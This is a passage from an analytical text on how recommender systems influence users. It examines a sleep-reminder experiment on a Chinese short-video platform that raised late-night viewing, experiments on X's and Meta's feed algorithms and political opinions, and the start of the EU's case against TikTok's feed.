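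Simulations provide stronger evidence when they test a measuring tool. If Carroll and colleagues' method had failed to recover the tastes they had written for simulated users, it would hardly have been worth trying on real logs. It succeeded under favourable conditions, including a roughly correct choice rule.

Later mathematical work shows that a recommender can change tastes substantially without any incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse how a common type of algorithm that assumes tastes are fixed behaves when users' tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes. But the less it explores, the more it can polarise people.

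A simplified example shows why. Suppose a user's taste lies between −1 and 1, and every recommendation moves it a tenth of the way towards the item. One user starts at 0.1 and another at −0.1. The app picks at random between the two ends of the scale 40% of the time, and otherwise shows each user items from the end they lean towards. Their tastes settle around the average of what they see, which is 0.6 for one and −0.6 for the other. If the app picks at random only 10% of the time, they settle around 0.9 and −0.9. The two users started almost alike and end up nearly at opposite ends, even though the app favoured items only because they matched each user's taste.

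Setting γ to 0 would not prevent this polarisation, since the algorithm is not optimising to change anyone's tastes. More exploration would reduce it. The result again depends on the assumption that people are drawn towards what they see. Lankireddy and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which people who followed film recommendations received a narrower range of suggestions over time but had a positive experience.

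A platform could test Carroll and colleagues' method on real people by forecasting what users would choose under a new recommender, giving that recommender to a random half of them, and comparing the forecasts with what that half chose. Even accurate forecasts would leave some doubt about the users' tastes, because different tastes can lead to the same choices.

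## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, changed the feeds of a random tenth of its users to encourage them to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers as a friend would that it was late and time to sleep. The platform gave these clips a small advantage in the chosen users' feeds. Those users then spent more time on the app late at night than other users did.

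Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang analysed the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They argue that the clips led the recommender to identify something people already wanted to watch. The experiment provides good evidence that viewing rose, but much weaker evidence about why.

### One extra term in the ranking formula

A typical user of the platform receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the reminder clips, engineers added one term to the usual ranking score:

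score = f(user, video, context) + b × (1 if all three conditions hold, otherwise 0)

Here f is the ordinary score, which depends partly on context such as the time of day. The conditions were that the user was in the treatment group, the time was between 1 and 5 a.m., and no reminder had yet appeared in her feed. The platform did not tell the researchers how large b was. The boost made a reminder more likely but did not guarantee one, and nobody received more than one boosted clip. Users in the control group could still see a reminder if it ranked high enough without the boost.

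The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and left the other 90% with their usual feeds. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them through the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards. The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before the campaign.

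During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. A separate analysis by week gives slightly different figures for the campaign and also covers the period after the boost ended.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 afterwards | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
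| Week 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Week 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 | +3.6% | no clear difference |

The weekly analysis shows the uncertainty in these results better because it uses one figure per person. The daily analysis appears to treat eight days of one person's viewing as if they came from eight different people, which understates the uncertainty. In the weekly analysis, the 95% range for the increase during the campaign week is about 12% to 16% for late-night use and 1.2% to 2.9% for total use. The late-night increase is beyond reasonable doubt, but the small increases in total use after the campaign are less certain.

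### People the boost should not have affected

About a third of the panel, 68,520 people, never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the boost could not reach them. Among them, 1.9% of the treatment group and 1.8% of the control group saw a reminder, and the two groups used the app equally. Both results are expected if the boost worked as designed.

Luo and colleagues selected people for this check by what they did during the campaign, which the campaign may have influenced, so they repeated it with people who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign. Total use did not change in this group either. Late-night use was about 2% lower with the reminders than without them, which may be due to chance or to a small intended effect on people who rarely stayed up. Either way, the overall increase came from people who were already watching late at night.

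Live streams provide another check, because the ranking formula for short videos does not control them. Time spent on live streams did not change during the campaign or afterwards. If the celebrities had just made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

### How one clip could change a feed

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. Unlike in ordinary exploration, the platform overrode the ranking for another purpose and produced new data as a side effect. The explanation has four steps:

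1. The recommender underestimates how much a user likes celebrity clips and rarely shows her any, as with Ana and the cooking clips.
2. The boost puts a celebrity clip in her feed that the ordinary ranking would have left out.
3. She watches it, and the recommender records a reaction that it would otherwise not have seen.
4. The recommender revises its estimate and shows her more clips of related kinds, which keep her watching after the boost has ended.

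Their mathematical model adds a reason why the recommender would not correct itself without the boost. Changing a feed has costs, such as retraining, so the platform ignores small changes in its estimates. The model updates an estimate like this:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × what the new data suggest

The weight ω is larger when the new data are more informative. Suppose a user would most enjoy a feed with 10% celebrity clips, but the platform's estimate is 2%, and it changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than one percentage point. Routine data have a weight of 0.05, so the estimate rises to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4%, and the feed stays the same. After the boost, the weight is 0.25, so the estimate rises to 4% and the platform doubles the share of celebrity clips in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues call the range of estimates that lead to no change the "inaction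 zone".

Other companies' tests support the idea that a recommender can learn from exploring, or showing videos it would not normally show. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that did not, then used both models in the same ordinary recommender on one of the largest short-video platforms. Users of the first model were more satisfied, by the company's measure, and the gap grew over three months. But that system explored continuously, while the sleep campaign boosted at most one clip per person.

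### What appeared in the feeds afterwards

If the recommender had learned from the campaign, the treatment group's feeds should have changed. Luo and colleagues divided videos into 38 categories and compared each category's share of the recommendations.

| Category | Usual share of feed | Relative change in campaign week | Relative change in weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
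| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Film and television | 9.63% | +0.3% | 0.0% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

To explain the pattern, they measured how often each category had appeared before the campaign in the feeds of people who liked celebrity clips. Categories that appeared there more often tended to gain more. Their explanation is that the recommender raised its estimate of how similar a user was to celebrity fans and showed her more of what those fans watch.

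The details fit this account less well. Games gained much more than celebrity clips, and by the later weeks the gain for celebrity clips was very small. Eleven of the 28 celebrities were singers, but music declined. Eighteen were actors, but film and television hardly changed. These results do not rule out learning, since a recommender may group videos in ways that do not match human categories, but they weaken the case that it had detected a taste for celebrities.

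A change in viewing hours could also have produced the pattern. The formula uses the time of day, so feeds at 3 a.m. may contain more games and fewer books than feeds at noon. If so, people who watched more at night would have received more games even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

Luo and colleagues also found that people played a slightly larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, and the increases did not follow the celebrity pattern. They take this as evidence that the clips had not acted as advertisements for celebrity content, and suggest that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. But tired viewers may also let more videos play, which would raise the share in every category.

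Their last test divides users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. The recommender should have had the most to learn about people in the middle, who had shown some interest but not much. The celebrity share of the feed did not rise in the group that had received the most. It rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the next two groups, and by 0.6% in each of the last two. This looks like the predicted pattern, but none of these groups differs significantly from the one that had received the most. The prediction is also rather flexible, since a large rise in the lowest group would have fitted the theory too. A recommender has the least evidence about whether someone likes celebrity clips when it never shows her any.

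### Whether the effect is too large

Only 18.48% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group, so the campaign reached an extra 16.22% of users. If it affected nobody else, the whole difference in late-night use came from them:

14.75% ÷ 0.1622 = 91% of average late-night use

Luo and colleagues report 92.85%, using an instrumental-variable estimate. Here that means the same calculation, dividing the effect of random assignment on viewing by its effect on seeing a reminder. Their figure is slightly higher because they express the result as a percentage of estimated use among people who saw no reminder, which is a little below the control group's average.

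Both figures use an average that includes the third of the panel who were never on the app at night. Without those people, average late-night use is about one and a half times as high, so the people who saw a reminder because of the boost increased their viewing by about 60% rather than nearly doubling it. The increase would be smaller still if the boost mainly reached the heaviest night users, who see more videos and so have more chances to see a reminder. But some people saw the clip only late in the week, so their use must have risen by more than the weekly average on the nights that followed.

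Total use rose by an estimated 13.5%. For someone who normally spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, that is about 15 extra minutes a day in the campaign week, after a single clip of less than thirty seconds. Each person received at most one boosted clip during the eight days, or about one in 3,200 recommendations. Luo and colleagues give the figure as at most one in 400, but 400 is the number of videos in one day.

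The result looks even more surprising next to an experiment at Facebook Watch, a video service, described in *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023). For four weeks, videos from unfamiliar creators made up about 6% of some users' recommendations. The researchers also trained two models, one with the data from these videos and one without. Showing the videos without learning from them reduced engagement by 0.53%, while using the model trained with their data, without showing the videos, raised it by 0.28%. Doing both did not clearly change how much people watched. The sleep campaign changed a far smaller part of the feed and had a much larger effect.

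The timing also fits poorly with the learning explanation. In the model, viewing rises during the campaign because the boost itself makes the feed a better match for the user, and the recommender learns afterwards. But a single clip can't improve a week of feeds by itself, and the effect was largest in the campaign week and halved in the next. For learning to explain this, the recommender would have had to learn within days. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok, reports that recommendations there do not reflect what a user has just done. It also reports that removing a few videos from a feed quickly makes the experience worse, so small changes can matter.

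A chain of recommendations that began with the reminder might explain the size of the effect. A user watches a singer's reminder to the end, the app offers another clip of the singer, the user watches that too, and within a few days dozens of such reactions have changed the user's feed. Luo and colleagues do not follow individual users from the reminder to the next few videos, which would be the most direct way to check.

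The researchers think their estimates are, if anything, too low. The platform trains its models on both groups' data, so anything learned from the treatment group may also have changed the control group's feeds and narrowed the gap. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, calls this symbiosis bias and confirms that it occurs on a large real platform. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a case in which one group watched more newly published content, and the data from that viewing then trained the other group's recommender. Because shared learning affects both groups, it cannot explain the difference between them, which must come mostly from what the platform learned about individual people, starting with one reaction to one clip.

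The instrumental-variable estimate also assumes that being in the treatment group affected viewing only through the reminder. If the campaign changed anything else for people who were on the app at night, the estimated effect per person reached is wrong. The increase itself is well established, but an effect this large from so small a change needs to be replicated on another platform.

### A taste revealed or a taste created

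If the recommender did change people's feeds because of how they reacted to the clips, the clips may have revealed a preference people already had or created a new one.

The mathematical model cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that each user's taste is fixed. In the model, a platform can discover a hidden taste but not create one.

The lasting effect also doesn't show whether people's tastes were old or new, since a new taste may last as long as an old one that has just been revealed. The changes in the feeds are evidence only of what the recommender did. The comparison by earlier exposure might have helped if it had been more precise, but it measures what the platform had shown people rather than what they liked.

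The small number of boosted clips somewhat favours the first explanation, because thirty seconds seems enough to reveal a taste but hardly enough to create one. If a chain of recommendations followed, though, people could have acquired new tastes from the later clips. The decline over eight weeks is weak evidence against the first explanation, because a stable taste that the recommender had identified should not have faded so soon. But the control group may also have caught up, as the recommender identified the same tastes there by ordinary means.

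Behaviour alone may never show whether a person's tastes have changed or only her beliefs about them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) analyses people whose tastes are fixed but who have to learn them from experience. When an experience combines several things, they cannot tell which one they enjoyed. For example, a viewer might enjoy a clip because of the joke but credit the actor. She would then choose more of his clips and gradually lose interest. An outsider would see a taste appear and disappear, although what she enjoys had stayed the same.

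A taste for celebrities cannot directly explain much of the extra viewing. Across all 38 categories combined, people in the treatment group played about 3.8 more videos a day than those in the control group during the campaign, and fewer than 5% of the extra videos were celebrity clips. Late-night viewing rose in general, and people might neither have wanted this all along nor have come to want it.

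Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, found that viewers of an American series of very short dramas watched 82% more than they intended. A newer version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), infers how much paying viewers planned to watch from how much credit they bought, since the pricing made the sensible amount to buy depend on their plans. That version estimates that each temptation to continue lasts about eleven minutes. Episodes last one minute, so the next one starts long before the temptation has passed. If something similar happens on the Chinese platform, a clip that persuades a viewer to stay for one more video could make her lose much more sleep than she intended.

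Habit could then make the effect last without any change in the recommender. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports that temporarily paying people to use social media less had lasting effects, and estimates that 31% of social media use results from self-control problems. A week of late nights could similarly cause a lasting increase in use. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it predicts that people would repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos in their feeds changed. That objection is much weaker if the mix changed only because people were watching at different hours.

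The results are slightly more consistent with revealing an existing taste than with creating a new one. Habit and weak self-control are at least as good as either of these at explaining why the effect is concentrated late at night.

### The opposite of what the platform intended

The platform publicly presented the campaign as a way to protect users' sleep, and also used it to study how a change in ranking affects behaviour. The platform earns more from advertising, virtual gifts and online sales when people stay longer, so it profited when the campaign failed. Luo and colleagues give no sign that anyone at the platform planned this.

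The reminder was not manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, because viewers could see what the celebrities wanted them to do and why. Under Klenk's account, the reminder differs from the videos that followed it, because it gave people a good reason to stop watching. The recommender chose those videos because people were likely to watch them, whether or not they had any reason to be awake.

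If the platform ran the same campaign again, it would know what effect to expect. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use such campaigns deliberately to find tastes their recommenders have missed, but acknowledge that this conflicts with using the campaigns to protect users' well-being. A company that paid celebrities to encourage people to go to bed, when its aim was to keep them watching, would be hiding its purpose.

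### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A new experiment could begin by varying the clip. Each user would see a celebrity telling them to sleep, the same celebrity talking about something else, a stranger telling them to sleep, or a randomly chosen video. If the random video had the same effect, neither the celebrity nor the message would be the cause. According to *KuaiRand* (2022), the Chinese app Kuaishou has already put randomly chosen videos into users' feeds for two weeks without telling them, and recorded twelve kinds of reaction.

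The platform could also copy the design that Mahajan and colleagues used. For a random half of the people who saw each clip, it would delete their reaction to it from the data that shape later feeds. If late-night viewing rose only among people whose reactions were kept, the recommender's learning would be responsible. If it rose equally in both halves, the clip had changed people's behaviour directly. The platform would also have to delete reactions to any related videos that followed, or the recommender could learn the same thing from those. It would have to train the two halves' models separately, which leaves less data for each, as Brennan points out.

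To distinguish latent tastes from created ones, the platform would need to measure tastes before the campaign. Asking people what they expect to enjoy, as Aridor and colleagues did on MovieLens, may not work for a kind of video they have never watched. The platform could instead show everyone a few random celebrity clips some weeks earlier, without letting the recommender learn from their reactions. If the campaign mainly revealed latent tastes, its effect should be largest among people who had already enjoyed those clips. If it created tastes, people who had been indifferent to the clips should enjoy another random set more after the campaign, while similar people in a control group should not.

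Even if users had a latent taste for celebrity clips, that would not show that they wanted to watch them at 3 a.m. To find out, the platform could ask a random sample of people opening the app at night how long they planned to stay, then compare their answers with how long they stayed. The question might make them notice the time and leave earlier, so the platform would also need to compare their viewing with that of people it had not asked.

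## How X's feed changed whom people follow

After the Chinese platform showed a user the sleep reminder, it could learn only from what she watched. On X, formerly Twitter, a user who likes a post can follow the account behind it, and she will then get that account's later posts even if she turns the recommender off. X records the follow as her own choice, which it is, but she might never have seen the account if the recommender hadn't shown it to her.

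Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on how the algorithm affects people's politics. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used a recommender that reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow.

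Anyone could switch tabs, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each to one of the tabs. They paid participants $2.50 to stay on that tab for about seven weeks and then answer a second survey. Between July and September 2023, 4,965 people completed the study. All of them had agreed to take part, unlike the users in OkCupid's and Facebook's experiments.

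### Switching the algorithm on and off

Before the study, 1,206 participants (24%) used the chronological feed and 3,759 (76%) used the algorithmic one. The study randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, so it could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

| Result after seven weeks | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
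|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions. The score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, and the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points. Following of conservative accounts rose by 3.7 points.

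Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The algorithm did not make people more likely to call themselves Republicans. It also did not change affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

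Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political measures. This part of the experiment had three times as many people, so it should have detected any reversal. The combined index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a fall of 0.12.

Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years on the feed could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table suggests that the effect may level off. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had already been using it. But people who choose the chronological feed differ from those who keep the default, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

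### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% of those in the algorithmic one. Political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), as did entertainment accounts (51.6%, compared with 42.4%).

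Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, which is unsurprising because 46% of the sample were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%.

The changes in content were fairly small compared with the changes in opinion. One possible reason is that the type of source changed more than the political balance, with posts from activists replacing some posts from journalists. Another is that people followed some of the accounts they discovered and so saw more of their posts.

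### Follows that remain after the algorithm is off

Gauthier and colleagues collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow more liberal accounts or more news outlets.

The extension saved both feeds whichever tab a person was using, so the researchers could also look at the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%. There was no such difference before the experiment. Since the "Following" tab shows only followed accounts, the obvious explanation is that people who switched had followed new conservative accounts.

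This could explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. Users who discover an activist through the "For you" tab and follow him will keep seeing his posts after they switch to the "Following" tab, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still influence what they see.

The study offers only indirect evidence that people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to after they switched it off. The researchers collected the list of accounts each person followed only once, after the second survey, so they could not observe whether people kept or dropped those accounts after the switch. They infer that people kept them because, among those who began on the algorithmic feed, people who switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on.

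The experiment also doesn't show that the new follows caused the changes in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people's feeds but not the accounts they followed. People may have changed their minds because of posts in the "For you" tab and followed conservative accounts as a result. It is unclear whether the new opinions would last, because the researchers measured them while people were still being paid to use the algorithmic feed.

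### How strong the evidence is

For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports of which tab they used. About 85% said they used the assigned tab always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, 89% were on the assigned tab when it checked. People who ignored their assignment would usually make the groups more alike, so they are more likely to have reduced the measured effect than to have created it.

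The statistical evidence for the individual results is modest. If the algorithm had no effect, differences as large as those for policy priorities, the Trump investigations and conservative follows would each still occur by chance about one time in forty. The true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The combined index is stronger evidence, because a change that large would occur by chance only about one time in 250. Using one index also avoids picking the most striking answers from a long survey.

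The results on follows are the least certain, because they come from only 556 of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues describe the 3.7-point increase as a higher chance of following at least one conservative account. But the margin of error is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in groups this small, so the figure is probably the average share of followed accounts that were conservative.

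People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. They might also be easier to influence. If so, the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off would be due more to this than to the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the measured differences, but they accept that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could matter.

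Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. The experiment covered only X, during one summer, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company. Several experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) warn that the direction of the effect could differ in other countries. X can change its algorithm at any time, and may have done so during the study.

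A stronger test would return some of the newly exposed people to the chronological feed after seven weeks. For a random half of them, a browser extension could hide every account they had followed during those weeks. If only that half moved back towards their earlier opinions, the follows would have caused the lasting effect.

### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

If a recommender has influenced whom people follow, a chronological feed already reflects some of that influence. This matters because people often treat a chronological feed as what users would see without a recommender, and researchers use it as a baseline to measure what a recommender adds.

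For example, a user follows 20 accounts that all post equally often, and two of them belong to activists. Her chronological feed is 10% activist posts, while her algorithmic feed is 30%, a difference of 20 points. Over the next few months, she follows five more activists she found through the algorithmic feed. She now follows 25 accounts, including seven activists, so her chronological feed is 28% activist posts. If her algorithmic feed is still 30%, an auditor who compares the two feeds now will find a difference of only 2 points and may conclude that the algorithm hardly matters.

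If the same user switched the algorithm off, she would notice little change, because activist posts would fall only from 30% to 28% of her feed, not back to the original 10%.

Follows therefore have the same problem as film ratings on MovieLens and purchases on Amazon, which record the platform's own influence along with people's tastes. A follow can have a more lasting effect than a rating or a purchase, because the user keeps getting the account's posts until she unfollows it. A platform could reduce the problem by recording where a user first saw each account she follows. It could then estimate what her feed would contain without the accounts she found through recommendations, though she might have found some of them anyway.

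### Meta's 2020 election study

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on chronological feeds came from Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting American users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 presidential election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

*First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that people who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those moved to a chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time on them. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. The study found no significant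 change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, cited these studies as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. But Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithm, often after years of using it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, objected that by late 2020 many users had already joined very large groups that would keep filling their feeds with harmful posts (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, also said the result could not show what the world would have been like without social media over the previous 10 to 15 years.

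The X experiment gives these objections some support, because it found effects from switching an algorithm on but none from switching it off. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages people followed and which groups they joined, three months of a chronological feed would not have undone that.

However, this explains less of the Meta result than it may seem to. Guess and colleagues studied affective polarisation as one of their main outcomes, and switching X's algorithm on didn't change that either. Even if Meta had run the opposite experiment, it might have found no effect on polarisation. The X study found effects on opinions about current events and policy priorities, so a similar experiment on Facebook should measure those.

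*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment whose result is also harder to explain by persistent follows. The experiment reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, including posts from friends, pages and groups they had chosen themselves. This partly removed the influence of their earlier choices, but it had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

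Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists other possible explanations. The three-month study period may have been too short. People on the chronological feed also saw posts from friends who were still using the algorithm, so the algorithm may have influenced them indirectly. For example, if an algorithm rewards angry posts, people will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too.

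When people leave a platform for an experiment, they lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In 2020, leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but that result did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance. These findings are consistent with followed accounts having a lasting influence, though people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and gain free time.

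### Whether people want the posts they engage with

A follow may not be good evidence that a user wants to see an account's posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten from the user's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every post, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

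Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its choices of political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts it chose were much angrier and more hostile to the other party, and they made readers feel worse about that party.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Users' answers show that the algorithm was not giving them the political posts they wanted, but a company that looked only at time spent would conclude that it was.

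Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by what the person said they wanted to see. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mainly because people had rejected posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other party stayed about the same, while hostility towards the reader's own party fell. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore show them fewer posts from people who disagree with them.

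The comparison also depends on the chronological baseline, which the algorithm affects because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, it influences whom people follow over time. If a user follows an activist the algorithm showed her and comes to like his posts, her favourable answers about them will count in favour of the chronological feed. Some of that feed's advantage on political posts could therefore come from earlier recommendations. Earlier recommendations could also make the chronological feed look worse, if they led people to follow accounts they no longer care for.

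*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in posts on X with the values that 715 American users said they held. It attributes the mismatch between the two to what people engage with.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The X experiment compared two complete feeds, which differ in many ways at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post. Their experiment also took place on X without the company's help, during the 2024 presidential campaign.

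The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their "For you" feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

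Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

Each result would occur by chance about one time in 28, so neither is very strong evidence by itself. Together they are stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. People also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, and about five points more while using the feed with more of them. These differences in mood did not appear in the survey afterwards. The researchers measured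 feelings towards the other party only once after the experiment, the next day, so the effect on those feelings could also have been short-lived.

In this experiment, ranking changed how people felt within days, so a recommender can influence people without changing whom they follow. The result also helps explain why the larger experiments found no effect on polarisation. Switching off a whole algorithm can remove some hostile posts while adding other political content, as it did on Facebook, and the two effects may cancel out.

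Reducing hostile posts had no clear effect on how often people used X or how much they liked and shared posts, though the study was too small to rule out modest declines. A two-month experiment with similar aims compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

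### Whether a chosen follow can be part of manipulation

Participants in the X experiment who followed conservative activists chose to do so after seeing their posts, and could unfollow them at any time. No one has manipulated a commuter who picks up a newspaper that someone left on a train, likes it, subscribes and gradually changes her mind about immigration. The case is less clear if a company studied which paper each commuter would pick up and left it on their seat.

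Susser and colleagues would ask whether the user understands why she is seeing an account. Most people probably assume that the "For you" tab picks posts they will like, which Milli and colleagues' results suggest is roughly true in general but wrong for political posts. A user who switches to the "Following" tab may make a bigger mistake, because she is likely to think the algorithm no longer influences what she reads. If it led her to many of the accounts she follows, it still does, even though the list looks to her like a record of her own choices.

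On this definition, someone must also have intended the influence to be hidden. The experiment provides no evidence that anyone at X did, because it measured the algorithm's effects and not the reasons for them. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues supports this to some extent, since it found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

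Klenk's account does not require such an intention. If X showed a user an activist's post because she was likely to react to it, regardless of whether it gave her any reason to change her mind, the recommendation was manipulative. Her decision to follow him doesn't change that, but it does affect how to judge what happens next, since the "Following" tab then shows her his posts only because she asked for them. If his arguments persuade her over several months, it is harder to say that the recommender manipulated her into agreeing with him, even though she first found him through a manipulative recommendation.

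Ashton and Franklin propose asking people which changes they welcome, and X could fairly easily do this for follows. It could show each user the accounts she had followed through recommendations, along with the post that first led her to each one, and ask which she wanted to keep. If she kept them all, that would be good evidence that X had not manipulated her, although months of reading those accounts might have influenced her decision.

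## How European regulators judge TikTok's feed

Whether X manipulated the people who followed activists it had recommended depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has brought a case against TikTok that does not rely on any of these accounts. It argues that TikTok's feed can harm some users, and that the company neither studied this danger properly nor did enough to reduce it.

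The European Commission is using the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, to judge TikTok's feed. The law puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission can investigate and fine these platforms itself. IT-Online reports that the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. In 2026 it sent the company three sets of preliminary findings, which are formal charges that a company can answer before the Commission decides. The February findings concern addictive design, the July findings concern the safety of minors' accounts, and the November findings concern the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed.

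### The February charges

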